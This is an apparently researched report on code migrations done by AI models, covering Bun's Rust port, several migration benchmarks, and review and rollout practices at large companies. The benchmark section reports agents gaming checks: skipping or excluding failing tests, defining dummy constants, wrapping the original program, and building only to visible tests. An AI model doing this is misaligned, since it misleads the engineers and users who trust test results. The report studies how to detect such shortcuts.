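Kelley also argues that the team could have fixed the bugs in the Zig version with enough work. Bun 1.4 fixes 128 bugs that Sumner could reproduce in the last Zig version. In one test, building the same project 2,000 times used 6,745 MB of memory with the old version and 609 MB with the new one. The team had tried to fix this leak in Zig, but didn't merge the change because it was hard to be sure the cleanup was right. This supports the choice of Rust, although it can't show what the same effort would have achieved in Zig.

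Some of the disagreement is about facts. Sumner writes that the team had constantly fuzzed Bun's functions, running them on random inputs to find crashes. According to Kelley, the team had said on calls that it wasn't fuzzing anything. Sumner also credits a 2–5% speedup to optimization across C++ and Rust code, and Kelley replies that Zig had supported this kind of optimization all along.

#### Who read the code?

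Liu (2026) objects that Claude both wrote and reviewed the code, so no person had read all of it. That is true. The port added 1,009,272 lines, which would take almost 12 days to read at one line per second without a break. Sumner later explained that people reviewed the port by comparing many files side by side and checking that the reviewing agents caught real discrepancies.

AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port as serious engineering, citing the guide, the trial run, the reviewers and the way Sumner corrected the process when agents misbehaved. These steps make the port much more credible than one produced from a single prompt. However, they are evidence about the method, so judging the result also requires looking at the regressions.

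#### Undefined behavior and unsafe code

Rust lets programmers turn off some of the compiler's checks inside blocks marked `unsafe`. Mistakes there can cause undefined behavior, so the language no longer specifies what the program does. The program may work for years and then fail after a compiler update. A tool called Miri detects many such cases by running the code, but it is slow.

On May 15, a day after the merge, a user reported that Bun's code failed a Miri check. *Opinion on Bun's RIIR* notes that Bun's bot wrote a fix and Claude reviewed it, but the fix was still pending on May 18. The user concluded that the team had not run Miri before merging and didn't yet know Rust's tools well. That week's changelog, *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), lists other fixes for undefined behavior along with 36 security problems, some of which may have come from the Zig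 version.

By July, the code contained about 13,000 `unsafe` keywords, covering about 27,000 of its 780,000 lines. Sumner says that 78% of the unsafe blocks are a single line, such as a call to a C library or a pointer that came from C++, and that some will always remain because Bun depends on C and C++ libraries. Zig doesn't mark unsafe code this way, so the same risks were harder to find in the old code. A mistake in one unsafe line can corrupt memory that safe code uses, so more of the program is at risk than the unsafe lines alone.

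The team has since added Miri to its automatic checks for a growing part of the code and completed 11 rounds of security review with another Claude product. It also fuzzes all of Bun's parsers continuously. The fuzzing had led to about 15 fixes after 100 billion runs.

### After the release

Claude Code was the first widely used program to run on the new version, from June 17. Willison (2026) confirmed this by searching an installed copy, which contained the names of 563 Rust source files. Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux, and Sumner writes that otherwise "barely anyone noticed." This is good evidence that Claude Code kept working but weaker evidence about other programs, because millions of copies of one program use the same parts of Bun. The database company Prisma also tested the port and found that the memory leaks and connection failures it had seen with the Zig version were gone.

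Everybody else had to wait for Bun 1.4 or install a test version. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* lists release dates that Sumner announced and missed, starting with July 7. The port had taken 11 days, but Bun 1.4 didn't come out until August 20, 14 weeks after the merge.

Fifteen days later the team released version 1.4.1. Its release notes, *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026), list fixes for 202 issues, and describe 15 of the bugs as regressions in 1.4.0. These are some of them:

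| What went wrong in 1.4.0 | Software affected |
|---|---|
| Deleting a folder and its contents with `fs.rmdir` failed | Prisma's database client |
| A program could exit before its network connection opened | `testcontainers`, a testing tool |
| Web requests with a timeout of four seconds or less stopped too early | Any program with such a timeout |
| Macs could not find servers whose names only a company's VPN knows | Programs on such networks |
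| Turning an array that contains itself into text caused an error | The graphics library three.js |
| Bun saved a compiled program in a different folder by default | Build scripts that look in the old one |

These 15 regressions are in addition to the 19 from July, which the team had already fixed. But the port didn't necessarily cause the new ones. *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026) shows that the release also changed how Bun allocates memory, replaced its code for data streams, and adapted hundreds of details to Node.js, the older runtime that Bun imitates. The array error probably came from JavaScriptCore, the C++ engine inside Bun, which the port left alone. The release notes don't separate these causes, so we know only that the port caused at least 19 of the 34 regressions on the two lists.

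The label may also be incomplete, since one fix without it restores a combination of `bun update` options that version 1.3 accepted and 1.4 rejected. Releasing the port with so many other changes made it harder for users and the team to tell where a failure came from.

The quick repairs introduced new errors. Bun's notes for version 1.4.2 list two regressions from 1.4.1, one of which broke programs built with the web framework Elysia. They also describe a failure in a library for the chat service Discord. The library starts a worker (a separate thread), waits for an event signaling that the worker is online, and only then listens for messages. In Bun 1.4.1, the worker's first message could arrive before that event, so the library missed it and waited forever.

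## Changes that pass the checks and still alter behavior

Bun's port passed its tests on every platform but still caused at least 19 regressions. One project isn't enough to tell how common this is, but researchers can measure it by having a model migrate many programs and then running tests the model never saw. Some also read the edits to find out how the model got the visible tests to pass.

### Tests kept from the model

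In *RepoMod-Bench*, Li, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had agents translate 21 open-source programs into another language, such as the JSON processor jq from C to Go. Unit tests that call internal functions stop working after a translation, so the researchers chose programs that people use through a command line or web requests, and converted the programs' existing tests to use only this interface. For the toy store, such a test might run `toys show 120` and compare the printed text. The test works for any language and any way the agent organizes the code.

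All 11,616 tests had to pass on the original programs first. The agents had four hours per program and never saw the tests. They used two models from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, each in two different coding tools. At least 95% of the translations built in every setup, but on average they passed only 30–48% of the hidden tests. The results depended heavily on the size of the original:

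| Lines in the original program | Hidden tests passed, on average |
|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 91.3% |
| 10,000 to 50,000 | 66.9% |
| Over 50,000 | 15.3% |

The first group contains only three programs, one of them 14 lines long. Of the twelve attempts in this group, eleven passed more than 95% of the tests and one failed every test.

Much of the fall comes from unfinished work. For the task manager Taskwarrior, agents typically wrote 10 to 12 of more than 52 commands, which anyone trying the new version would soon notice. Other errors are less obvious, such as an off-by-one error in one translation of tokei, a program that counts lines of code. That translation failed 96% of the tests, but somebody who only ran it and glanced at the numbers might have accepted it.

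### An hour to find a difference

Newer models finish more of the work, so a larger share of their errors may be small ones. Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Refactor Bench*, tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, on 20 open-source projects. Seven projects had to move to another language, seven to another framework, three to another platform and three to another build tool. The agents had 6 to 30 hours for each. Hong and colleagues evaluated the results in three steps:

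1. A model checks whether the old language, framework, platform or build tool is really gone.
2. The new version has to pass every one of the fixed checks for its project. The researchers recorded these from the original program and kept them from the agent. There are 130,118 in total.
3. Six other agents get an hour each to find a remaining difference. A difference counts only if the agent writes a test that passes on the original and fails on the new version.

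| | Runs |
|---|---|
| All runs | 520 |
| Completed the migration | 340 |
| Also passed every fixed check | 88 |
| Also withstood all six agents | 28 |

The fixed checks missed a difference in 60 of 88 migrations (68%). Agents that found a difference took a median of 17 minutes. Claude Opus 5 did best at the migrations too, but its most successful setting, in 20 attempts, produced only five of the 28 migrations in which agents found no difference.

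The 68% rejection rate depends on which models the searching agents use. The two agents that used Claude Opus 5 each found a difference in more than half of the 88 migrations, while the four that used other models each found one in 22–26%. Without the two stronger agents, 46 migrations would have been accepted instead of 28. A better model would probably find more differences. But a single obscure difference was enough to reject a migration, so 68% is not the share that would have disrupted users.

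Many of the rejected migrations came close to passing. Of the 340 completed migrations, 58% passed at least 99% of the fixed checks, but only 26% passed them all. Eighteen failed exactly one. Four models moved the same web application from Vue to React, and all failed the same one of 21,769 checks. The old version sent visitors from `/` to `/#/`, while the new versions left them at `/`. According to Hong and colleagues, this change would break every bookmark and shared link.

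Migrations between build tools passed the fixed checks most often, at 54% of those completed. But the searching agents found differences in 28 of the 34 that passed, compared with 11 of 25 for framework migrations. Hong and colleagues point out that a build migration leaves most of the program's own code alone, so the remaining differences tend to be in places the fixed checks don't cover. The build-tool results come from only three projects, so the exact rates could easily change.

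These results don't replace the 15.3% for large translations, because the projects were different, the agents had more time, and none of the projects that changed language had more than 39,800 lines. The results also don't show how well the newer models would translate a 100,000-line program.

### When a hidden test is too strict

Upgrades of single libraries have the same problem. In *Update from Hell*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) collected 203 upgrades in which a bot raised a version number and a person then had to repair the code. They gave agents the old repository, told them to upgrade the library, and then ran the tests from the original pull request. The best setup for each model passed in 49.3% of cases with GPT-5.5, 43.3% with Claude Opus 4.8, and 28.1% with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

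One of these upgrades resembles the toy store's migration. A Go library for the code-hosting service GitLab widened its IDs from `int` to `int64`. Two agents using GPT-5.5 changed the code that calls the library but left in place a helper function that converted the IDs back to `int`. The hidden test failed because it required `int64`.

But the library's migration guide allows programs to convert the IDs back. Go's `int` has 64 bits on a 64-bit computer, so the conversion would lose no digits there. A failed hidden test therefore doesn't always mean that a user would notice a difference, so the success rates may be somewhat too low.

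Tests that an agent writes for itself are a weaker check. *FeatureArc* (2026) studied agents that added features to programs in several stages, which is a different task from migration. When an agent's own tests passed at the end of a stage, its code passed the hidden tests only 52.7% of the time.

### Passing by a shortcut

An agent can also make the tests pass without solving the problem, for example by deleting a failing test or the code that makes it fail. This usually lowers test coverage, so *FreshBrew*, from October 2025, checks coverage too. It uses 228 Java projects whose tests run at least half of the code. An upgrade from Java 8 to 17 counts as successful only if the program compiles, the original tests pass unmodified, and coverage falls by no more than five percentage points.

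With the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 63.2% of the projects passed the tests, but only 52.3% also kept their test coverage. About one in six of the projects that passed the tests therefore failed the coverage check.

The researchers chose the five-point limit after classifying 50 attempts. Legitimate changes lowered coverage by less than 2.5 points, and every drop of more than five points came from a shortcut. However, many shortcuts lowered coverage by less than five points, so the limit misses them. In a project of 10,000 lines, an agent could leave 500 previously tested lines untested and still pass.

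Three examples show how the shortcuts work:

- Gemini 2.5 Flash changed a project's `pom.xml` file so that the build left out two failing tests.
- GPT-4.1 edited a failing test so that it skipped itself on newer versions of Java. Comparing the names of the tests before and after, as MigrationBench does, would probably not reveal this.
- o3-mini accepted a passing test although the part of an online shop that tracks shipments could no longer start. The program caught the error and wrote it to a log, so the test didn't fail. The drop in coverage exposed the problem.

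Forbidding agents to edit the tests doesn't prevent all shortcuts. *TimeMachine-bench* (Fujii, Morishita and colleagues, 2026) forbade test edits in 100 Python projects whose tests had stopped working after library updates. Claude Sonnet 4 got the tests to pass in 99 projects and GPT-5 in 91.

The researchers also compared the edits with the smallest repair a person had found. On average, 78% of the lines Claude Sonnet 4 changed were part of this repair, versus 54% for GPT-5. Extra edits aren't necessarily harmful. Many of GPT-5's extra edits were duplicated lines, inserted because it misidentified where an edit ended.

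One of Claude Sonnet 4's repairs was more serious. The project used pysnmp, a library for managing network devices, which had moved some constants to another module. The model looked for them in several places, then defined dummy constants with the same names. The program could start again, and the tests passed because they didn't depend on the real values. Any code that did depend on them would now get wrong values. Fujii and colleagues found several cases like this but don't say how many, so the 99% measures only how often the tests passed.

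#### Keeping the old program

Hidden tests cannot detect when an agent keeps the old program instead of translating it. In an early trial of RepoMod-Bench with ten programs, OpenAI's coding tool Codex passed 99.5% of the hidden tests, but only three of its programs were real translations. Five ran the original program and returned its output, and two relied on existing libraries or copied projects. Li and colleagues then prohibited such shortcuts in the prompt and report that the shortcuts stopped.

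This is why Hong and colleagues first check whether the migration took place. Of the 118 runs in their study that passed every fixed check, 30 failed this first step. Five of those had translated a C program into Rust statement by statement and kept its manual memory management. The researchers rejected them because the migration was meant to make memory handling safer. Bun's developers deliberately started with this kind of port and planned to improve it later, so whether such a port counts as a shortcut depends on the purpose of the migration.

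Agents that can see the tests may also build too little. *Building to the Test* (2026) asked agents for a library. When the agents could see the tests, they put the tested behavior into a demonstration program and left the library unused or missing.

### When the tests themselves migrate

Errors in migrated tests can go unnoticed for longer, because those tests are supposed to catch mistakes in later changes. *Testing Framework Migration with Large Language Models* (Alves, Montandon and Hora, 2026) evaluated GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 on moving Python tests from the unittest framework to pytest. It used 40 migrations that developers had already done by hand and varied the prompts and settings, which gave 480 results. Claude Sonnet 4's tests ran successfully in 51.7% of cases and GPT-4o's in 45.4%.

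Success depended much more on the project than on the model. In Ansible, a tool for managing servers, 167 of 168 attempts succeeded, while all 156 failed in redis-py, a library for the database Redis. In redis-py, the models used new database connections in place of the one the project prepares for its tests, which caused errors that were easy to see.

In every successful case, the share of the project's code that the tests run stayed the same. Alves and colleagues conclude that the migrated tests preserved the behavior of the originals, but coverage is weak evidence for this. Suppose a model migrates the toy store's test for labels and drops the expected value:

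```python
# Before
assert label(120) == "0000000120"

# After
assert label(120)
```

Both versions run the same lines, but the second accepts any text that isn't empty, so it would pass even if the zeros disappeared. Moreover, the researchers measured coverage for the whole project, where other tests may run the same lines anyway. They acknowledge that a migrated test can pass without keeping its original purpose, but they didn't count such cases. A better check would be to plant a defect in the program and confirm that both the old and the new test fail.

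### Four causes

These failures and the ones from companies' migrations have four main causes, which can overlap:

| Cause | Example | Why the checks can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody found a dependent | The warehouse program that reads the toy store's dates | Its tests don't run, or it has none |
| The code looks the same but means something else | Bun's erased assertion | The code compiles, and the tests use ordinary inputs |
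| The agent took a shortcut | Dummy constants in place of the real ones | The shortcut satisfies the check |
| Nobody tests the property | The order of Cloudflare's aliases | There is no expected result to compare |

#### A dependent that nobody found

Luo and colleagues had two models label the reasons for 1,262 failed upgrades, with a third settling disagreements. A failure could have several labels. The most common was incomplete migration (36.5%), where the agent updated some of the affected code but missed the rest. Next were wrong results after the upgrade (31.5%) and a wrong diagnosis (28.6%). In 5.6% of the failures, the agent weakened or bypassed the tests. The first two models agreed only moderately, so the order of the top three labels is uncertain.

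All the studies in this section, including this one, cover one repository at a time, so their counts leave out dependents in other repositories, such as the thousands of pipelines downstream of Spotify's datasets. This cause is probably more common in large companies than the percentages suggest.

#### Code that looks the same

Gitleaks searches code for passwords and keys left there by mistake. It recognizes them with regular expressions, which Go and Rust interpret slightly differently. Some patterns that worked in the original Go program failed silently or matched the wrong text after translation to Rust. In RepoMod-Bench, GPT-5.2's translations passed 3–6% of the tests for this program, while those by Claude Opus 4.5 passed more than 90%. A user might not notice such an error, because a scanner that misses a password reports nothing, just as it would if the code were clean.

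The searching agents in Hong and colleagues' study found similar errors on very unusual inputs. The original go-yaml, which reads configuration files, accepts a comma as the decimal separator in a time, as in `21:59:43,10`, because Go's standard library does. The Zig translation treated the same value as ordinary text.

Upgrading a dependency can also change what a line of code does without anyone editing that line. *Who Broke Me?* describes a chat program for voting on coffee shops that upgraded the JavaScript library lodash from version 3 to 4. The program calls `_.sample()` with the number 3 to get three random items. The old version returned a list of three, but the new one ignores the number and returns a single item. After the upgrade, the program stored an empty list of coffee shops. Six tests failed, but the error messages named only the test file, not lodash, so the cause was hard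 to find.

#### Properties nobody tests

A migration can change behavior that is not part of a program's normal output. The original version of the database SQLite deletes two temporary files when a user changes a certain setting. One migrated version deleted only one of them, and Hong and colleagues' fixed checks did not catch the difference. In moving the cryptography library PyCryptodome to a new build tool, five models produced a package that worked but had lost its description, so its page in Python's public package directory would have been blank. A fixed check caught this only because the researchers had also compared the package's metadata.

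Speed is easy to overlook in the same way. RepoMod-Bench measures whether a translation builds and how many tests it passes, so a translation that takes three times as long to run as the original can get a perfect score if it stays within the time limits. Error messages and the order of results are easier to check, since a test can compare them exactly. But someone has to decide that they matter, and many tests are written to ignore them so that harmless changes don't cause failures.

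### Failures in running systems

Benchmarks can show that a migrated program differs from the original, but companies have to report what happened after the release to show whether anyone was affected. Checkly and Bun both reported on migrations written by models and explained what caused several failures. Checkly's retries failed when it moved its own accounts to the new service, and errors in Bun's port crashed some users' programs.

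Other published outages involve upgrades but can be explained without a language model:

- Buffer, a service for scheduling social media posts, updated a dependency for one program. This rewrote a file that fixes the library versions for the whole monorepo. Unrelated code then got different versions, and the website stopped working. Buffer reports that reverting the change had no effect at first because it didn't start a new build. The site recovered about 25 minutes after engineers declared an incident.
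- GitHub had a failure in its code review service in June 2026. ilert's *Postmortem Library* explains that the service had automatically used the latest release of a dependency. GitHub now fixes the version and checks new ones for compatibility first.
- Spotify reported in September 2026 that an automated upgrade had passed its safety checks and then failed in production, according to Luo and colleagues. They don't say whether a bot or a model made the change.

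These cases show that harmful upgrades can get past a company's checks, whoever writes them. They can't show whether models make such failures more or less common. Outages in which a coding agent deletes data or changes a live server are a separate category, because they concern what an agent may access rather than whether migrated code still behaves as before.

Estimating a failure rate would require knowing how many programs were migrated, how many of them teams rolled back or had to repair, and how long teams monitored them. Amazon and Spotify published no failure figures for their Java upgrades. Comparing the rate with that of manual migrations would require the same figures for migrations done by hand, which companies have little reason to collect.

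Even a company that wanted to publish such figures could miss some failures. When the toy store's deliveries stop in September, the engineers may record an error in the warehouse program, and the migration will still count as a success unless somebody traces the error to the Java upgrade.

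## Review, ownership and gradual release

Once a change has passed its checks, somebody still has to accept it, merge it and put it into production. Language models have sped up these steps much less than the work that comes before them. How much these steps slow a migration depends partly on whether the company keeps its code in one repository or many.

### One repository with many owners

In Google's monorepo, the tool Rosie splits a central team's change along project boundaries and ownership rules. Every directory has a list of people who may approve changes to it. Wright describes how Rosie tests each part of the change, sends it to an owner likely to be able to review it, and adds other reviewers if that person doesn't respond. Rosie also limits how many parts of one migration can be open at a time.

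In the ID migration, 306 people from 149 teams, spread across 37 offices and 12 time zones, reviewed 595 changes. That is about two changes per reviewer, so a typical reviewer had little chance to learn what tends to go wrong. The three developers who ran the migration saw far more of the changes and could more easily notice a repeated mistake.

Small IDs usually needed no further work after the merge. The two largest, which account for 224 of the 595 changes, could affect several teams at once. For these, the code's owners had to get involved before the release, and the new versions went into production slowly. Ziftci and colleagues write that their system didn't help with this step, so the developers' estimate that it halved the total time doesn't mean it sped up the riskiest part.

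Review also limited the pace when Google moved 5,359 test files from JUnit 3 to JUnit 4. The model could have produced the edits faster, but Nikolov and colleagues limited the number of changes per week to avoid overwhelming the reviewers. The migration averaged about 400 files a week over three months.

Reviewers and developers left about 87% of the model's code in that migration unchanged. This suggests that the code was good, but it may also reflect how people review such changes. Wright reports that code owners often give large migrations only a cursory look because they trust the team behind them. Google therefore sends many of these changes to a global approver, who can approve edits anywhere in the repository. The approver uses tools that automatically accept the expected edit, and reads only the exceptions. Chromium's *Chrome Large Scale Changes* describes a similar process, in which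 the person making the change can temporarily approve it for every directory and a colleague checks a sample.

Reviewing a sample of the edits works well if a script has made the same edit everywhere. A model may solve the same problem differently in each file, so more of its edits look like exceptions and reviewers can infer less about the rest from a sample.

Owners at Google can question a change and appeal to a committee, but they can't veto the whole migration. They also can't keep using the old version of a library, because Google allows only one version of each in the repository. Halfspace's *Monorepos and Forced Migrations* (2021), a newsletter by a Google engineer, describes how this affected one owner. An engineer in Europe migrated a library and broke the author's system in an unexpected way. By the time the alerts went off, it was night in Europe. The author needed special permission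 to go back to the old function, because the other team had made any use of it a compilation error. Rolling back the whole release would have removed an urgent fix for another problem. Finding someone who could approve an exception took most of a working day.

The author reports that such incidents happened at least twice a month. This is one person's experience from before Google used language models for migrations, but estimates of the time a migration saves rarely account for days like this.

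### Bloomberg's 2,333 pull requests

Bloomberg has thousands of repositories, and a team can accept, reject or ignore a pull request. For low-priority migrations, a central team used to publish instructions and ask every other team to do the work. Now the pipeline makes the edits, and the central team checks them in batches for obvious mistakes before passing them on.

Corchero and colleagues counted the pull requests opened by April 30, 2026 and checked what had happened to them by June 30:

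| | C++ build system | Python packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 2,039 | 294 |
| Merged | 698 (34.2%) | 31 (10.5%) |
| Rejected | 165 (8.1%) | 64 (21.8%) |
| No decision | 1,176 (57.7%) | 199 (67.7%) |
| Merged, as a share of those decided | 80.9% (698 of 863) | 32.6% (31 of 95) |

Teams merged 729 of the 2,333 requests and made no decision on 1,375, or 59%. The 1,375 include requests that a bot closed because they had been open too long.

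The last row covers only the requests that teams decided on, and the undecided ones might turn out differently. If teams merged all of the undecided requests, the overall C++ rate would reach 92%. The true figure will probably be much lower, but it should exceed 34.2%. The pipeline opened its requests in a few batches, while teams merged them at a steady pace. The C++ merges had not slowed two months after the last request.

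#### Why the two migrations did so differently

Low priority probably explains most of the cases where a team made no decision. Neither migration had a deadline or fixed a security problem. The owning team had to review the change and take the risk, while the benefit was spread over the whole company and many years. When a migration is urgent, Bloomberg funds it and tracks it to completion. Low priority can't explain why teams accepted most of the C++ changes they decided on but rejected most of the Python ones, because both migrations were low priority.

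Corchero and colleagues attribute much of that gap to how changes are checked. A C++ change arrives already built and tested, while a Python change may not fail until the owning team deploys it. Another reason they give is that the C++ projects fall into a few groups of similar repositories, so a correction for one repository improves the requests for many others, whereas the Python repositories include many one-off cases.

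The more uniform code also had better checks, so we can't tell from these two migrations whether uniformity or checks mattered more. The C++ migration had other advantages too: it started earlier, an engineer helped part-time with its reviews, and teams may see a new build system as less risky than a new way of packaging programs. Bloomberg plans to run each project's own tests before it opens a Python request. Comparing merge rates before and after that change would give better evidence, provided little else changes at the same time.

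#### Teams that rejected the request and migrated anyway

The 64 rejected Python requests came from 51 repositories. In 34 of these, the owning team later did the migration itself, and 14 of those teams reused most of the generated changes. Developers often said they started over because they couldn't add their own commits to the bot's branch. To correct a small mistake, they had to close the request and open another.

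If each of the 14 repositories counted as one accepted request, the Python rate among decided requests would rise from 33% to 47%. Counting all 34 would raise it to 68%. The higher figure overstates the pipeline's contribution, because the other 20 teams may have done most of the work themselves. But the requests may have prompted them to do migrations they would otherwise have put off. Corchero and colleagues don't report what happened after teams rejected the C++ requests.

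Who opens a request can also affect who may approve it. *We stopped doing migrations by hand. A bot does them now* (Alvis, 2026) describes a system at CircleCI, which sells tools for building and testing software. A bot account opens the requests so that anyone on the team can approve them, since an engineer couldn't approve a request opened under their own name. After a colleague asked for a change to more than a hundred repositories, the system opened 150 draft requests by the next day. Alvis reviews such drafts in bulk before the teams see them, and considers this step essential. The 150 is the number of requests opened, so it can't be compared with Bloomberg's merged changes.

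### Automatic merging at Spotify

Spotify keeps most of its code in thousands of repositories, and its teams used to take weeks or months to merge routine changes. To avoid this delay, Spotify's Fleet Management system lets whoever writes a migration decide whether to merge it automatically, without requiring the owning team's approval. The change must pass all the repository's tests, and the system merges only during the owning team's working hours.

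Teams can opt out, but they must give a reason, and Spotify encourages them to set an end date. Teams had opted out only about 50 repositories when Spotify described the system. The most critical repositories must pass additional checks before anything merges automatically.

In 2022, the system opened more than 270,000 pull requests. It merged 77% automatically, and people merged another 11%, only about half of the remaining requests. Some of the remaining requests were optional suggestions, such as giving a program less memory, and others may have failed their tests.

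Updates spread much faster as a result. New versions of Spotify's backend framework used to take about 200 days to reach 70% of backend services, and now take less than seven. When engineers discovered a severe security flaw in the logging library Log4j in late 2021, Spotify patched 80% of its backend services within nine hours.

These figures come from scripts, though, and many of the changes only raised a version number. In March 2026, Spotify's agent Honk had 1,000 pull requests merged every ten days, a pace that would pass Bloomberg's 729 in just over a week. But Spotify hasn't published how many pull requests Honk opens, so the share that gets merged is unknown. The total may also include changes that engineers asked for in Slack, and a team is more likely to merge changes it requested.

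InfoQ reports that people still review most of Honk's work, and that review has become the bottleneck. Spotify wants to close stale pull requests, which suggests that some of Honk's go unanswered too. It also lets the engineer who runs a migration approve its pull requests, and is considering merging documentation changes automatically. Spotify's experience shows that automatic merging works for scripted changes in well-tested code, but there is much less evidence that it works for changes written by a model.

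Some companies have a model do the review. Vercel, a web hosting company, reports in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* that an agent reviews and merges 58% of the pull requests in one of its repositories. The average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9. These are mostly everyday changes rather than migrations, and a faster merge is little evidence that the new code behaves like the old.

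### Releasing to a few users first

A reviewer sees the changed lines and perhaps the code around them. If another program relies on undocumented, untested behavior that the change breaks, the problem often first appears in production. A gradual release limits how many users are affected before anyone notices the problem.

Google's *Canarying Releases* describes the usual method of gradual release. Engineers install the new version on a small part of a service, the canary, for a limited time and compare it with the rest, the control. Both handle real requests at the same time, so a busy evening or a network problem should affect them equally.

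Suppose the toy store puts its migrated code on 5% of its servers, with the badge's shift still wrong:

| Measure | Old version (95% of servers) | New version (5% of servers) |
|---|---|---|
| Pages that fail to load | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Average response time | 80 ms | 80 ms |
| Pages with a "new" badge | 30% | 0% |

Most monitoring covers the first two rows, where the new version looks perfect. The third row makes the error obvious within minutes, but only if somebody has decided to count badges. Engineers still have to choose what to measure in a gradual release, although they don't have to predict which input will cause a problem, as they do when writing a test. For a migration, it makes sense to compare each kind of output's share of the total, because those shares should stay the same.

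Gradual releases catch many errors even with simple measurements. CloudKitchens' *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* reports that an early version of its system, which looked for problems such as crashes and running out of memory, prevented several dozen production bugs a month. After improvements, the system caught 82% more bad releases than in the previous quarter, while the number of canary releases rose by 28%. That is about 42% more per canary release, although the releases may also have become worse.

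#### When one change reaches a thousand services

A canary protects one service at a time, but a migration in a monorepo can reach hundreds at once, and each may start its own release within hours. Uber's *Controlling the Rollout of Large-Scale Monorepo Changes* analyzed 500,000 changes to the company's Go code. About 1.4% affected more than 100 services, and 0.3%, or 1,500 changes, affected more than 1,000.

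Uber ranks its services in six tiers by how critical they are. A large change goes to the least critical tier first, and the next tier gets it only after enough services have installed it successfully. If too many services have to roll it back, the system stops the release everywhere and notifies the change's author. A service with weak monitoring therefore benefits from other services' alerts.

During the delay, the most critical services can't release their own new features. In a simulation with Uber's first settings, the second most critical tier waited at least 40 hours. Uber then adjusted the settings so that every service could proceed within 24 hours if the release started between Monday and Wednesday.

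Spotify uses a similar system for its data pipelines, many of which run only hourly or daily. It divides them into groups, partly by how important their data is, and upgrades each group only after enough pipelines in the earlier groups have run successfully. But Spotify acknowledges that some bad changes quietly corrupt data. If a pipeline ran successfully but wrote wrong numbers, the system would count it as healthy and continue the release.

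#### Failures that appear somewhere else

Monitoring only the migrated program can miss failures in its dependents. When the toy store starts printing delivery dates without hyphens, the warehouse's program fails, but the store's own servers have no errors. Cloudflare's change to the order of its answers likewise broke devices on other people's networks.

Google Cloud partly addresses this by grouping customers with similar workloads and alerting engineers when one group's results suddenly get worse, even if the average over all customers looks normal. The company also runs artificial workloads that imitate common uses. These methods can detect a problem that affects a certain kind of customer, as long as it shows up in Google's measurements. They wouldn't detect a customer's program misreading a response that Google's servers delivered correctly.

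Google Cloud's releases typically take a week, with a waiting period after each step so that slow problems can appear. Some problems take longer, as with the toy store's September dates, so Google Cloud keeps monitoring after a release ends. If something breaks and engineers can't rule out a recent change as the cause, they roll back the change by default and investigate later. This rule makes sense for unstated behavior, because engineers can restore the behavior without first understanding what depends on it. It works less well months later, when the migration no longer counts as recent and other code relies on the new version.

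### Changes that a rollback can't undo

Restoring the old code restores the old behavior only if that code can still work with everything the new version left behind. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* identifies changes to data formats and communication between servers as the most common reason rollbacks fail. For example, a new version may start compressing the data it saves. The old version doesn't decompress data, so it can't read anything saved since the release.

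Stored IDs cause the same problem. Suppose the toy store's new version gives a toy the ID 3,000,000,000, and engineers then roll back to the 32-bit version. The number doesn't fit, so the old program may stop with an error, or it may keep only the lower 32 bits and read the ID as −1,294,967,296. In that case, the toy would get a badge it shouldn't have, because the number's top bit is set, and searches for the original ID would fail.

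A gradual release can itself cause failures, because the old and new versions run at the same time. In another of AWS's examples, two servers send each other a signal every five seconds to show they are still running. If either receives no signal for longer than that, it closes the connection. An engineer changes the interval from five seconds to ten, a one-number edit that few reviewers would question. The change works once every server has it, but during the release, old servers keep disconnecting from new ones.

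Amazon's engineers avoid both problems by splitting such a change into two releases. The first prepares every server to accept the new form while it still produces the old one. The second starts to produce the new form. For the toy store's IDs, this would work as follows:

| Version | IDs it can read | IDs it gives to new toys | Can engineers go back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32-bit | 32-bit | |
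| First release | 64-bit | Still within the 32-bit range | Yes, to the original |
| Second release | 64-bit | Any 64-bit number | Only to the first release |

Amazon usually waits a few days between the two releases, because engineers can't safely return to the original version after the second. They also check that every server has received the first release. Finding all dependents is a problem here too. If nobody knows that the warehouse program reads toy IDs, the program will fail after the second release.

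The first release can also reveal unstated behavior. Existing toys with negative IDs would lose their badges at this stage, while engineers can still undo everything. But errors that affect only large IDs can't appear until the second release, so tests with large IDs matter most for the part of the migration that is hardest to reverse.

AWS recommends practicing the rollback before the release. Engineers install the new version on half of the servers in a test environment, then on all of them, and then roll back in the same two steps. Each stage must last long enough for every regular job to run. In one case, Amazon's test environment had only one server per service, so the two versions never ran side by side, and an error reached production even though every test had passed.

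Upgrading a language can make saved data unreadable even if nobody edits the code that saves it. AWS advises against saving Java's built-in collections directly, because a new version of Java may change their internal structure, and programs then can't read what the old version wrote. As with the toy store's dates, neither the compiler nor a test that saves and loads within one session detects the problem.

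### Who pays for a cheap change

Writing a change by hand took engineers about as much effort as reviewing one, which limited how many changes a single person could send to others. Wright explains that better tools removed this limit at Google long before language models did, so one engineer could create work for reviewers all over the company. Google responded with a committee of about a dozen people who look at each large migration before it starts. The migration's author has to explain its purpose and estimate how many separate changes it will involve. Occasionally the committee suggests that a migration isn't worth doing, for example if it would correct a common typo that will keep coming back.

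Bloomberg's experts estimate that a manual migration takes about two days for a C++ project and one or two for a Python program. The 729 merged changes would therefore have taken about 1,400 days by hand. This estimate comes from the team that built the pipeline and doesn't subtract the time that owning teams spent on review, testing and deployment.

Suppose these steps take half a day per C++ project. A team that had planned to migrate anyway saves a day and a half, but a team that would have kept the old build system for years spends an extra half day, and much of the benefit may go to the people who maintain the company's build tools. It can be reasonable for the second team to ignore the request, even if the code is perfect.

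Migrations also compete for reviewers' time with a growing number of other changes, and a team will usually review its own features first. At Anthropic's 2026 conference, Niklas Gustavsson of Spotify said that the company's engineers now open pull requests 76% more often, mostly with the help of an agent.

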